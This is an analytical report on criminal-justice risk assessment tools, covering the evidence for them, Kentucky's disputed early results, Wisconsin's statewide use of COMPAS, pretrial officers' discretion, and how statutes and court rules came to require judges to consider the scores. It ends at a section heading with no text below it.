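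The endorsements also differed in legal weight, although none could bind a court. States can adopt, change or ignore a model code, and a resolution commits only the people who vote for it.

### What the research could support at the time

By the time the chief justices voted in 2007 and 2011, studies had shown that several tools predict reoffending, including a 2002 evaluation of Virginia's worksheet. This evidence was respectable but less impressive than the word "critical" implies. In a review for Congress, the Congressional Research Service (2015) concluded that the most common tools could predict violent reoffending with moderate accuracy, and that none was better than the rest.

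The claim that tools predict better than judges relied mostly on psychology research. Since the 1950s, researchers had found that simple formulas usually match or beat experts at forecasting human behavior. Casey and colleagues explain that people apply information inconsistently, forget how common an outcome is, and give weight to facts that predict nothing. This is good reason to expect judges to do worse than a formula, but many of the experts in the older studies were clinicians rather than judges.

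Testing judges directly is difficult because court records show outcomes only for the people they released. If a judge jails a defendant whom the tool rates low risk, nobody can observe whether he would have come back to court. In 2017 a team including Jon Kleinberg, the computer scientist who worked on the fairness proof, estimated the missing outcomes by comparing stricter and more lenient judges in New York City. They calculated that a machine-learning model could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 25 percent without jailing more people. The estimate supports the general claim about judges, but it came six years after the guide, and the model was far more complex than the point scales that courts use.

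Evidence on what happens after a court adopts a tool was the scarcest. One of the fuller evaluations, MDRC's 2019 *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, covers Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. It found less use of money bail and more releases, with no rise in missed court dates or new charges. The county had also changed other pretrial policies, so these results can't be attributed to the tool alone.

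### Kentucky's early success

Kentucky seemed to supply the missing evidence on results much sooner. A 2011 law attached a recommendation to low and moderate risk levels, and *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013) gave the first favorable account. That report came from Kentucky Pretrial Services, the agency that ran the assessments. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, later reexamined such early reports of less detention and less crime and found much less favorable results.

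The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, made the boldest claims. Kentucky judges began using the foundation's Public Safety Assessment in July 2013. That November, the foundation announced that such tools could help jurisdictions spend less on pretrial jail "while better protecting the public" (Laura and John Arnold Foundation, 2013). It had not yet published any results from Kentucky's courts, and its evidence came from the research done to build the tool.

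Eight months later, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation published *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014), an analysis of 56,866 defendants who were booked and released between July and December 2013. The share of defendants released before trial rose to 70 percent, from 68 percent over the previous four years. The share of released defendants with a new arrest fell from 10 percent to 8.5 percent. The foundation described this as a 15 percent reduction in crime by people awaiting trial, and credited judges who used the tool along with their own discretion.

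The trouble lay partly in cases that were still open. Pretrial rearrest means a new arrest before the case ends, so a defendant whose case drags on has more time to get arrested. Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants on the same day:

| | Cases that close in three months | Cases that last a year | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released defendants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| New arrest within six months | 40 | 30 | 70 |
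| New arrest before the case closes | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Truncation bias occurs when the data stop before all the outcomes have happened, and stop earlier for a new policy than for the old one. Suppose the true rearrest rate is 10 percent. After six months, a researcher finds a rate of 7 percent if she counts everyone, or 5 percent (40 arrests among 800 people) if she counts only closed cases. If she compares either figure with the 10 percent rate from an earlier year in which every case has closed, the rearrest rate appears to have dropped by 30 or 50 percent, even though the two groups of defendants behaved the same way.

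The foundation acknowledged the problem in a footnote, which said that a "small number" of cases remained open and that the final reduction would probably be between 10 and 15 percent. In April 2015, the ABA Journal's *Kentucky tests new assessment tool* reported that the state's own figures after 12 months instead showed more missed court dates and more new crimes. Tara Boh Klute, who ran Kentucky Pretrial Services, remained confident in the tool. She told the magazine that the "public safety rate," the share of released defendants with no new arrest, had moved between 90 and 92 percent since 2011 and was 91 percent in the tool's first full year. It's hard to see any effect on crime, good or bad, in those figures.

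Even with complete data, the comparison would have been weak. The foundation compared six months with the average of the previous four years, without a similar group of courts that kept their old practice, so anything else that changed in Kentucky could have affected the results. Kentucky's courts had also been using a different risk assessment tool since 2006, so at best the analysis compared a new tool with an old one. It could not show how judges would have done without a tool.

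The report's claims about prediction were better supported. Of the released defendants with a violence flag, 8.6 percent had a new arrest for a violent crime, compared with 0.5 percent of the others. But more than nine in ten flagged defendants had no such arrest. The foundation also declared the tool racially neutral because Black and white defendants at the same risk level had nearly the same failure rates. A tool that is calibrated in this way can still have a higher false positive rate for one group.

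The foundation eventually removed the six-month report from its website, as Stevenson noted, but by then others had repeated its findings. The International Association of Chiefs of Police told its members in a blog post, *Reducing Crime and Unnecessary Detention*, that crime by released defendants had declined by 15 percent and that the number released had "increased by 70%." The share released had actually risen by two percentage points, to 70 percent.

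### The critics and the case against unaided judgment

Three weeks after the Kentucky report appeared, US Attorney General Eric Holder criticized the use of risk scores at sentencing in a speech to defense lawyers in Philadelphia. He warned against basing sentences on "static factors and immutable characteristics," as quoted by NACDL (2014), which hosted the speech. His examples included education and neighborhood, which people can change but which often correlate with race and poverty. According to HuffPost's *Eric Holder Warns Of Risks In 'Moneyballing' Criminal Justice*, he thought that scores could worsen unjust disparities if they determined sentence length, but he accepted their use in preparing prisoners for release. CBS News reported that his department had asked the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, to study the practice. By then, an agency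 in his department had been recommending evidence-based practice to state judges for seven years.

Sonja Starr, a law professor, made a more detailed argument in an article that year, *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*. She objected on constitutional grounds to giving people longer sentences for being male or poor. She also argued that the tools estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, while a judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how much a given sentence would change that likelihood. A young man might score high and still be more dangerous after prison than he would have been on probation. The treatment studies in the 2011 guide support her point, since the same program had opposite effects on different people.

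*The Promises and Perils of Evidence-Based Corrections* (Klingele, 2015) addressed the wider movement, which also included new diversion programs and sanction systems. Lawmakers hoped that these practices would shrink prisons and save money. Klingele, a law professor, feared that they could instead strengthen the system of correctional control that had produced mass incarceration. She had herself helped draft the Model Penal Code revision, which includes a section on evidence-based sentencing.

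Defenders replied that the critics were comparing the tools with an ideal judge. Real judges also weigh age, work and family, inconsistently and often without explanation. Richard Kopf, a federal judge in Nebraska, answered Holder nine days after the speech in *Like the ostrich that buries its head in the sand* (2014), a post on his blog, Hercules and the umpire. Some defense lawyers liked the tools too. Scott West, general counsel of Kentucky's public defender agency, told the ABA Journal that a score "allows a factual argument to rebut gut instinct."

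The defenders generally have the stronger argument on accuracy. Whether they are right about openness depends on the tool. Anyone can now check the points in the Public Safety Assessment, but when West praised it, the foundation had not yet published its nine factors, even though judges in all 120 Kentucky counties had been using it for well over a year. An unpublished formula is no easier to question than a judge's instinct, and a judge can at least be asked for her reasons. Neither reply addresses Starr's point about how a sentence affects risk.

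### From why use it to why not

The label also changed who had to justify their choice. Supporters of an optional tool have to explain why a court should adopt it. Once they call it evidence-based, a judge who declines to use it can seem to be rejecting evidence, even if she objects that nobody has shown the tool produces better results.

Statements by court leaders show part of this change. In 2010, Missouri's chief justice, Ray Price, told legislators that the state should move from "anger-based sentencing" to evidence-based sentencing, which made the alternative sound indefensible. A year earlier, Michael Wolff, a former chief justice of Missouri, and Paul De Muniz, Oregon's chief justice, had written that every sentence should aim to minimize reoffending, and that judges should depart from this aim only as far as other purposes of sentencing demonstrably required. Casey and colleagues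 reprinted the passage in the guide. Under this standard, judges would have to justify departing from the general goal of reducing reoffending, but would not have to follow a score.

In a 2017 proposal, the Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, called a statistical assessment of risk and needs a "core component" of evidence-based sentencing. By that definition, a judge who sentences without such an assessment isn't practicing evidence-based sentencing, even if she has read a lot of research.

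Any claim that this language changed what judges did rests mostly on inference. The American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), a blog post about Stevenson's study, warned that for some the tools had become "not an aid to judgement, but a substitute for it," but it named no court. David Tapp, a Kentucky judge, told the ABA Journal that the assessment had "definitely changed the way I decide" but had not limited his discretion. He attributed the change to the information the assessment gave him, not to its being called evidence-based. Adoption was also slow in pretrial work. Nearly eight years after the chief justices' first resolution, the head of the Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group, estimated in the same article that only about 10 percent of pretrial agencies used any risk assessment tool.

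## How the score became a routine part of the court file

Even with the national endorsements, someone had to choose a tool, find staff to run it and send the results to court before a judge saw a score. Usually an agency such as a corrections department or a pretrial services office did this work. The agency can therefore produce scores by default before any judge has asked for one or any statute requires it.

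### Wisconsin chooses one tool for the whole state

COMPAS and similar tools came to sentencing from corrections. At first, only probation and parole departments used them, to decide how to supervise and treat people, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections already had a form of this kind, the DOC 502. Staff filled it in when someone convicted of a felony or an assaultive misdemeanor began supervision in the community, and managers also used the results to assign staff. The department commissioned the Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument* to check the form's accuracy, which had last been checked in 1984.

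Wisconsin's judges took an early step toward bringing such scores into court in 2004, when an advisory committee of the state supreme court set up a subcommittee to study programs that might improve public safety and reduce incarceration. Under Judge Carl Ashley, the subcommittee designed a project called Assess, Inform and Measure. A 2009 summary on the Wisconsin Legislature's website describes the project's purpose as giving courts more and better information, including a person's risk of committing another crime. The Wisconsin Court System's *Phase I Report* lists five pilot counties: La Crosse, Marathon, Portage, Iowa and Eau Claire. Different parts of the state were using different tools at this stage, which was normal for Wisconsin, where counties tend to try reforms first and the state follows, according to *EBDM in Wisconsin*, the Wisconsin Criminal Justice Coordinating Council's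 primer on evidence-based decision making.

The Department of Corrections then chose COMPAS for the whole state, but accounts of the date differ. Tristan Cook, the department's spokesman, gave the year as 2010 in a statement included in Murphy (2017), *State Justice System Uses Racially Biased Test*. In mid-2016 he had told the newspaper City Pages that judges in every county had used COMPAS routinely since 2011. The supreme court dates the choice to 2012, and ProPublica gives the same year for the statewide launch. Most likely the department picked COMPAS in 2010, began using it in 2011 and completed the launch in 2012, although the court's wording doesn't quite fit this sequence. All of these dates fall before 2015, when a state appeals court approved the use of COMPAS at sentencing.

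So judges had asked for more information about risk, but the department decided which tool would supply it.

### One assessment for many decisions

In a 2012 presentation that Murphy describes, Jared Hoy, a policy adviser at the department, called the system a "giant correctional pinball machine" in which officers could use the scores at every "decision point." Cook listed presentence investigations, the classification of prisoners, supervision and release planning among the uses. He told City Pages that COMPAS had been a factor in more than 56,000 Wisconsin cases in 2015, a figure that doesn't separate sentencing from the other uses.

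After a felony conviction, the judge could order a presentence report, a document judges already knew, and the department attached a completed COMPAS assessment to it. In Loomis's case, the attachment showed three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, and listed 21 questions and answers about his record. Nobody in the courtroom had to request a risk score. This probably added little work for the department, since its staff would want an assessment of anyone they went on to imprison or supervise.

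The Wisconsin Department of Corrections knew that COMPAS was a poor fit for some of the judge's decisions. *COMPAS*, a set of slides by the department's Hoy, lists "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things that COMPAS is not. Loomis's presentence report carried a similar warning that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone is incarcerated or how severe the sentence is. Tim Brennan, who created COMPAS, testified in another Wisconsin case that he had not designed it for sentencing. But the department was sending the scores to the judge, who had to make both of those decisions. The prosecutor read out Loomis's high scores and called them factors in determining the appropriate sentence, despite the warning in the same report.

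There was a reasonable case for sending judges the needs scales, and Loomis did not object to them. A judge who grants probation also sets its conditions, and it helps to know that a defendant has a drug problem or no stable housing. That argument does not extend to the risk bars, which the department could in principle have left out.

When State Representative Evan Goyke asked to take the COMPAS assessment in 2016, a department agent spent a little more than an hour interviewing him. The software rated Goyke, a 33-year-old lawyer who had never been arrested, as low risk, but it also rated a criminal personality and criminal thinking "highly probable." When asked whether it is all right for a hungry person to steal bread, Goyke said yes, which raised his score for criminal thinking, and he had no way to explain his answer. He still wanted police, prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges to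 have the results earlier in the case.

Attaching the score to a report works only if the report reaches judges. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) studied a Pennsylvania sentencing tool that went unused, partly because counties had their own norms about presentence reports and partly because it was hard to get the information to judges. Distrust of algorithms was not the main reason.

### A free tool that needs no interview

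An agency that must interview each person for an hour will struggle to score everyone arrested over a weekend. The Public Safety Assessment avoids this problem because it uses only existing records. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley 2024), a study of the people who run pretrial tools, found that a larger share of defendants tends to arrive in court with a score where the tool needs no interview.

Courts pay nothing for the assessment, but Arnold Ventures attaches conditions. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Terms of Use*, last revised in November 2021, a court system must calculate the score for everyone who faces a judge's decision on pretrial release. The court must also consider the score at the first appearance. Arnold Ventures can demand evidence of compliance on 21 days' notice and can end the license for any reason.

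A county that adopts the tool therefore can't score only the defendants whose judges ask. When a county that had no score accepts the license, it takes on something close to a duty to consider one, without any act of the legislature. The duty is weaker than a statutory one, since the county owes it to a foundation, and the terms also forbid using the score to replace the judge or presenting it as the only criterion.

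Around 2000, only 12 US jurisdictions had a pretrial risk assessment tool, according to Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024). By 2022, 11 states used them statewide, as did 228 counties in other states. More than 600 jurisdictions had inquired about the Public Safety Assessment by April 2018, according to Arnold Ventures' *Arnold Foundation Seeks Partners for Expansion of Risk Assessment, Field-Shaping Research Agenda* (2018). That July, the foundation made it available to any jurisdiction that wanted it (Arnold Ventures, *Pretrial Risk Assessment Now Available to All Interested Jurisdictions*, 2018).

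The Media Mobilizing Project's *National Tools*, based on research done around 2019 and 2020, counted five states and 59 counties that used the Public Safety Assessment, and only 11 counties that used COMPAS before trial. By July 2026, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* listed four entire states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities, 123 of which began in 2019 or later. One of them is Harding County, New Mexico, which has 657 residents and could hardly have paid to develop its own tool. The list may include places that have since stopped using the assessment.

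In Wisconsin, the Public Safety Assessment spread county by county, starting with Milwaukee in 2016 and Dane in 2017. PBS Wisconsin reported that seven more counties had agreed to pilot it while legislators were still considering a bill clarifying that judges could take such results into account. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2020) named four counties using the tool that September, and the 2026 list has 13.

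Even when the software is free, courts need staff to run it. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research calls adoption "a large undertaking" and divides it into seven phases, which include listing the local offenses that count as violent, automating the scoring and training staff. *Jurisdictional Resource Factors Influencing Adoption and Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*, a study of seven counties, found that places that already had a pretrial services program were generally more likely to adopt the tool.

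The foundation still owns the assessment, while the Center for Effective Public Policy manages the website that distributes it. *A new scientific method for bail reform* (Negussie and Gaddy, 2023) reported in February 2023 that Arnold Ventures was supporting the program that helps courts adopt the tool. Funding may be less certain now. The Center for Effective Public Policy's *Smart Justice* (2025), slides from an October training session in California, reports that at least 35 counties in the state have the tool and lists "strategies to withstand funding cuts" among the challenges they face.

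### What officers do before a judge sees the score

Riley interviewed 74 people and visited eight jurisdictions. She began with 26 supervisors and data analysts in 11 states, then concentrated on Virginia, where she spoke to 48 people, including 16 public defenders. All 35 of Virginia's pretrial agencies use the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, which is separate from the state's sentencing worksheet. An officer interviews the defendant in jail and fills in the answers. The recommendation depends on the defendant's risk level and the type of charge.

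Officers who use the same form sometimes fill it in differently. One question is whether the defendant has a job. An officer told Riley that 20 hours of work a week was enough, and that he didn't care whether the person paid taxes on it. A colleague in the same agency said the minimum was 30 hours and odd jobs didn't count. The manual's examples of a history of drug abuse include treatment "in the past," with no limit on how long ago. To identify such a history, one officer looked for convictions, counseling or failed tests, while an officer elsewhere relied on her conversations with defendants.

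Some of the variation was deliberate. When a defendant was close to the line between two recommendations, one officer would "go back and play with it," changing the answers about work and drugs to see whether the result changed. It usually didn't, but when it did, he sometimes kept the new answer if he thought it was legitimate.

Officers can also override the recommendation openly by entering their own and writing a short explanation for the court. Under state guidelines, they should do this in no more than 15 percent of cases. An officer who wants to stay under the limit can leave the recommendation unchanged and describe aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report instead. Officers gave Riley several reasons for intervening. Some believed that a homeless heroin user was safer in jail. Others worried about being blamed, and one said he recommended against bond in rape cases regardless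 of the tool's result because he wanted any release to be the judge's decision.

Riley calls all of these interventions overrides, but they look very different to a judge. A formal override comes with a written reason that the judge can question. When an officer changes an answer instead, the score looks ordinary, and the judge can't see that the officer tried two versions of the form or which definition of employment the officer applied.

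Removing the interview takes away only some of this discretion. One manager in a rural county told Riley that counties in her state computed the Public Safety Assessment in different ways, because the state agency had told them to use the software's data fields however made sense to them. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centers, which makes training and oversight easier. But its officers also write reports on defendants' finances, drug use and past conduct, and Riley thinks these give them plenty of room to steer a judge away from the recommendation.

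Her interviews show that these practices exist, but not how common they are or whether they send more or fewer people to jail. Two officers with the same worry about drug use could make opposite recommendations.

### Who could decline to have a score produced

A county can choose not to adopt a pretrial tool, but whether it can refuse COMPAS at sentencing is less clear, because a state department writes the reports. Theresa Wetzsteon, the deputy district attorney in Marathon County, told City Pages in 2016 that the county had stopped using COMPAS while it waited for the supreme court to rule on Loomis's appeal. According to the same article, the department attaches assessments to reports anywhere in Wisconsin. The article doesn't make clear whether the department made an exception for Marathon County or local officials still received the scores but stopped relying on them.

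A Wisconsin judge can avoid the score by not ordering a presentence report, since state law provides that a court "may" order a presentence investigation after a conviction. But a judge who skips the report gives up much more than the score, because the report also describes the defendant's background. A search found no Wisconsin rule or form that lets a judge order the report without COMPAS, though judges may still be able to ask for this informally.

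Defendants have the most to lose by declining to be scored. In Virginia, they can refuse the pretrial interview, but those who do get no score. One public defender told Riley that a note describing a client as uncooperative "is used against the client," even though it has nothing to do with whether the client would return to court. Some defendants recorded as refusing may never have refused. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff reported refusals to avoid arranging interviews, or asked defendants whether they wanted to talk to the agency without explaining why they should. One manager raised the problem with the sheriff and concluded that little could be done.

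COMPAS also depends partly on an interview, so a Wisconsin defendant who refuses the interview might have no score, or one the agent pieced together from his file. The search found no state policy or county practice on refusals, and no record of how judges interpret them. Defendants cannot avoid a Public Safety Assessment score by staying silent, because staff can score them without their answers and the license requires staff to do so.

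## How laws and court rules turned optional use into required use

An agency can put a risk score in every court file on its own, but only a statute or court rule can require judges to use it. Kentucky added such requirements one at a time, so its statutes and court orders show what each one changed.

### Kentucky before 2011

In 1976 Kentucky banned bail bond companies and gave the courts their own pretrial officers, who interviewed defendants in jail. *From Bail Bondsmen to Risk Assessments*, a student capstone project by Ceesay, counts only four states with such a ban. Kentucky judges can instead let defendants deposit 10 percent of their bail with the court clerk, who normally returns most of it to defendants who keep to the terms of release.

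Kentucky's bail law also favored release without money. It directs judges to release anyone charged with an offense on recognizance or an unsecured bond, unless they decide that this would not reliably bring the defendant back to court or that the defendant is a flight risk or a danger. This presumption of release does not depend on a risk score. Pretrial officers calculated risk levels, but judges did not have to look at them, and many did not. Kentucky's reliance on scores therefore went no further than routinely including them in the file.

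### The 2011 law and the sentence added in 2012

Kentucky's House Bill 463, *An Act relating to the criminal justice system* (2011), changed both sentencing and bail. Under it, starting July 1, 2013, sentencing judges "shall consider" the results of the risk and needs assessment in the presentence report. The delay gave the state two years to prepare.

Judges had to consider the results, because the state code already defined "shall" as mandatory. The act defined evidence-based practices as those that research has proven to reduce reoffending reliably. A pretrial risk assessment instead had to be "objective, research based, validated," and to measure the risk of flight and of new crime before trial. A tool could therefore satisfy the law by predicting well, without proof that its use reduced crime.

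The legislature wrote a new section of the code for bail. Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options* reproduces the 2011 wording, which required judges to consider whether a defendant was a flight risk, was unlikely to appear for trial or was likely to be a danger to the public. If the risk was low, the judge had to release the defendant on recognizance or an unsecured bond (the text reads "shall order"). If the risk was moderate, the judge still had to release the defendant but also had to consider adding conditions such as a GPS monitor or drug tests.

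In 2012, the Kentucky General Assembly required bail judges to consider the tool by passing House Bill 54, which added to the state's new bail section that the court "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment." The requirement is often credited to House Bill 463, passed in 2011. For about a year, though, the section required judges to assess a defendant's risk and decide what to do about it, but not to consult the score. Legislators probably meant judges to use the score all along, since they had already defined it in 2011.

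The 2012 sentence required Kentucky judges to consider the score when deciding bail. The release rule is worded more strongly, as a presumption, but it applies if the defendant "poses low risk," and the judge, not the score, decides whether he does. If an officer reports that a man charged with threatening his former wife is low risk, the judge can consider the score, find him dangerous because of what he allegedly said, and set money bail without breaking the rule.

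The section also does not require written reasons for that decision. It requires them only when a judge denies a different benefit, a credit of $100 toward bail for each day in jail. Albright describes judges who had to give the officer a reason for departing from the recommendation, so that requirement probably came from another provision or from the courts' own procedures. The legislature was stricter about drug charges that would normally lead to probation. A judge who refuses to release a defendant on such a charge without money bail must find that the defendant is a flight risk or a danger, and must explain the refusal in a written order.

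The Kentucky Supreme Court approved guidelines for pretrial release in 2011, according to the list of orders in the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Administrative Orders*. The court maintained that judges' discretion was not limited. This is compatible with the statute, despite its repeated use of "shall," as long as the judge makes the finding of risk.

### A new tool under the same law

Kentucky replaced its questionnaire with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013 without needing a vote by the legislature. The definition in the state's 2011 law covers any validated tool that measures a defendant's risk of flight and of new criminal conduct before trial. The duty to consider the questionnaire therefore carried over to the new tool, even though it used different facts and the foundation that developed it had not yet published its formula.

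The law also doesn't say which scores count as "low" or "moderate," although its release rule depends on those labels. Officials could move the cut-offs without the legislature's approval, which could change how many defendants come before the judge with a label that favors release.

The release rule and the duty to consider the risk assessment still apply only to a "verified and eligible defendant," meaning someone whom pretrial officers can interview and assess, and whose identity they can confirm. The Public Safety Assessment can score a defendant who refuses to be interviewed, but under the statute he may lose the benefit of the release rule by refusing.

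### From volunteer counties to a statewide release program

Meanwhile, the Kentucky Supreme Court was building a separate program that would eventually release some defendants without a judge. It began with a bail schedule, a list that sets standard bail terms for each type of charge. In an order for 2010, the court authorized a one-year pilot in nine counties, meant to release more people charged with nonviolent offenses. According to the order, county and court officials had agreed to take part at the court's request, so a county could decline.

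The Kentucky Court of Justice lists five extensions of this pilot, the last to June 2014. The court also issued separate orders changing how the schedule applied in Campbell, Boone and Bell counties.

In 2013 the court authorized a second pilot that combined the Arnold foundation's risk assessment with a "non-financial" bail schedule, which released people without requiring them to pay. A risk score now helped determine who qualified for quick release. The orders named the participating counties, including Jefferson, which contains Louisville. In 2014 the court added Knox, Laurel and Letcher, then Harlan.

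Under the statute in FindLaw's *Uniform schedule of amounts of bail in designated nonviolent Class D felonies*, a court may refuse to set the scheduled bail amount but "must set forth in writing its reasons." If this requirement also applied to the non-financial schedule, as that schedule's name suggests, defendants who qualified had a stronger presumption in their favor than the release rule in House Bill 463, under which a judge could simply find that a defendant was not low risk.

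In 2015 the court dropped the word "pilot" and the list of counties from the title of its orders, and named the program the Administrative Release Program. The program became mandatory on January 1, 2017, according to a presentation by the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026). Pretrial staff must now check whether each defendant is eligible, and they contact a judge for a bail decision only if the defendant is not.

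The orders make it fairly clear that counties could stay out before 2017, at least at first. The 2010 order records their consent, the 2013 and 2014 orders applied only to named counties, and a program that "became mandatory" in 2017 must have been optional for someone until then. The uniform rule ended that choice. It is less clear whether a judge in a participating county could keep her own cases out of the pilots.

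Kentucky had adopted the most binding form of required use for eligible defendants. Those with a low or moderate risk level, a minor enough charge, and a clean enough record are released without a judge weighing the case. The rule is binding only in the defendant's favor, since someone who doesn't qualify gets an ordinary bail decision and may still go home.

### Kentucky's rules in 2026

The Kentucky Supreme Court has since changed who qualifies, usually by narrowing the group. During the pandemic it added an emergency release schedule alongside the program. The April 2020 version excluded any defendant who declined the pretrial interview. Some people at high risk of missing court could also be released without seeing a judge until August 2021, when Chief Justice Minton announced in *Supreme Court releases order amending emergency release schedule* (2021) that they were no longer eligible.

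Christopher, Sturtevant and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrial Release Decisions and Outcomes*, a report by the state courts' statistics office, describe three later rounds of cuts:

- In January 2024, the court renamed the program the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol. It excluded people on supervised felony probation, people charged with certain offenses during a disaster or civil unrest, and some drunk drivers, such as those who had a child under 12 in the car.
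- In January 2025, it excluded people charged with a Class D felony (the least serious class, with terms of one to five years) if they were at moderate risk both of missing court and of a new arrest.
- In June 2025, it excluded everyone charged with a Class D drug felony.

Few felony defendants now get administrative release. Christopher and colleagues counted 1,318 such releases among 23,944 felony cases in the state's District Courts from January through July 2025, about 6 percent. Their count excludes misdemeanors, which the program is mainly for.

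Removing the judge has also given pretrial officers more to decide. The charge codes don't show whether a drunk driver seriously injured someone, so officers read the police narrative for clues, such as an ambulance taking away someone other than the defendant. If an officer mistakenly releases a defendant who was not eligible, a judge can issue a warrant for the defendant's arrest.

The court had issued no further order on the program by May 2026, so the rules for Kentucky defendants depend on their charge and risk level. Pretrial officers release those who qualify under the protocol, and judges decide the other cases. Judges must consider the score if the defendant is verified and eligible, and must release him without money bail if they agree that his risk is low or moderate.

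Some legislators want the score to count for much more. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to pretrial release* (2025), a bill for the 2026 session, would replace the duty to consider the score with stricter requirements. Pretrial officers would have to release most low- and moderate-risk defendants facing minor charges, and judges would have to release many low-risk defendants facing serious ones. Money bail would be possible only for some high-risk defendants, after a hearing. The General Assembly had similar bills before it in 2024 and 2025. Neither can have become law, since the 2026 bill still shows the 2012 sentence as existing text.

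### Virginia made the worksheet routine but kept it advisory

Virginia adopted a risk assessment tool statewide but never required judges to follow its score. The General Assembly requested the tool in 1994 as part of the overhaul that abolished parole. The sentencing commission tested its worksheet in six judicial circuits starting in 1997 and, after an outside evaluation, extended a revised version to the whole state in 2002.

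Judges in Virginia must have the completed guidelines worksheets in front of them at sentencing and state on the record that they have reviewed and considered the guidelines. A judge who sentences above or below the guidelines must also file a written explanation, but a defendant can't appeal on the ground that the judge didn't file one.

Even this mild requirement does little to make judges follow the risk score. When the worksheet recommends an alternative sanction, the ordinary guidelines still recommend jail or prison for the same person, and the commission counts either choice as following the guidelines. A judge can therefore send a low-risk thief to prison for the usual term without explaining why she rejected the alternative. In Virginia, the score is produced by default and judges are formally expected to consider the guidelines that contain it, but they don't have to follow the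 score.

### What other states' laws require

Lists of states that "require" risk assessment often combine quite different duties. The wording shows who must act and what the judge must do:

| State and decision | What the law or court rule provides | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, sentencing | Courts may use a validated tool before sentencing an eligible adult | May consider |
| Ohio, sentencing | Courts that order an assessment must use the state's chosen tool | May consider |
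| Idaho, sentencing | A presentence report, if ordered, must include reoffending rates by risk level | Must receive |
| Oklahoma, community sentences | The judge must order an assessment before giving one | Must receive |
| Indiana, bail | The judge must consider the score if one is available | Must consider |
| Kentucky, sentencing | The judge must consider the assessment in the presentence report | Must consider |
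| New Jersey, bail | The judge must consider the score and recommendation, and explain a departure | Close to a presumption |
| Kentucky, bail | The judge must consider the score, and must release if she finds low or moderate risk | Must consider, plus a presumption of release that depends on her finding |

Ohio judges can choose whether to order a risk assessment, but a 2011 law requires any assessment they order to use a single tool, which the corrections department selects for courts, probation offices and prisons. Some surveys misread this law and list Ohio among the states where judges must consider risk at sentencing.

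Idaho's law specifies what the report must include but doesn't require the judge to read that part. The report must give the reoffending rate for people at the defendant's risk level, which is more useful than a label alone because a judge may not know what "high risk" means.

Oklahoma's community sentencing law combines several levels of obligation. A judge must order a risk assessment before choosing a state-funded community punishment. The score helps determine whether the offender is eligible, so it can rule out this lenient option. But the judge never has to choose it, even for an offender who qualifies. The state's new bail law is separate and imposes a duty to consider the score.

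In 2016, Indiana's supreme court adopted Criminal Rule 26, under which judges "should" use the results of an approved assessment when deciding whether an arrested person is too risky to release without money bail. Under a statute the legislature passed in 2017, judges "shall consider" the results "if available," so they must consider a score if they have one but can decide without it otherwise. The court rule also excuses courts from running an assessment if that would delay someone's release.

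New Jersey left judges much less discretion. Under a law that took full effect in January 2017, the police can hold a defendant arrested on a warrant for up to 48 hours while pretrial staff prepare the assessment. The judge must consider the assessment and the staff's recommendation, and has to explain her decision in the release order only if she sets release terms that differ from the recommendation. In practice, this works much like a presumption that the recommendation is right, although the statute doesn't formally create one.

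These laws are more alike in their rules for producing the score than in their rules for using it. Idaho, Oklahoma, Kentucky and New Jersey all require someone to give the judge risk information in the cases their laws cover. None of the eight provisions in the table requires a judge to accept the tool's estimate of a person's risk.

### Who could opt out, and what became of the right

Counties, judges and defendants may each have a way to avoid risk scoring, and each can lose that option in a different way. There are few documented cases of a state removing one of these options, and the clearest come from Kentucky.

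Counties there could stay out of the release program until January 2017, because the 2010 pilot required their agreement. After that, a county could no longer choose to send every defendant to a judge. It is not clear from the orders how many counties were still outside the program by then, or whether any of them objected.

Kentucky began requiring judges to consider the score at bail hearings in 2012 and at sentencing in 2013. This legal change had limited effect in practice because nobody can check whether a judge has considered a number. Judges lost more discretion in 2017, when the release program took release decisions for eligible defendants away from them.

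No state in this comparison has abolished a defendant's right to refuse an assessment interview, but some attach serious consequences to refusing. In Oklahoma, a defendant who willfully refuses the assessment can't get a community punishment. In Kentucky, anyone who declined the interview in April 2020 lost the chance of emergency release and had to wait for a judge, at a time when jails were especially dangerous. Few people would call that a free choice, though the state can fairly reply that officers need to confirm who someone is before releasing them.

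A right can also lose its practical effect without being repealed. Kentucky's statute on bail schedules still lets a judge refuse the scheduled terms if she writes down her reasons. But in 2017 the state supreme court changed the order of events, and defendants eligible for administrative release now leave jail before any judge hears about them. The judge has no occasion to refuse the terms, so the power is of little use in those cases.

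If a court switches to a risk assessment tool that uses only records, a defendant may no longer be able to avoid a score by refusing an interview. Kentucky switched to such a tool in 2013, although its statute still refers to defendants whom officers can interview.

Pilot programs can also make participation less optional, though more slowly. Officials agree to a one-year trial, as those nine Kentucky counties did for 2010, and the court keeps extending it. By the fourth year, some of the officials who agreed may have left office, and staff have built their routines around the program. A new judge who wanted to leave would have to undo a working system, which is harder than declining to join in the first place. The Kentucky orders don't show whether this happened to anyone.

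## How appeal courts approved the scores and what limits they set

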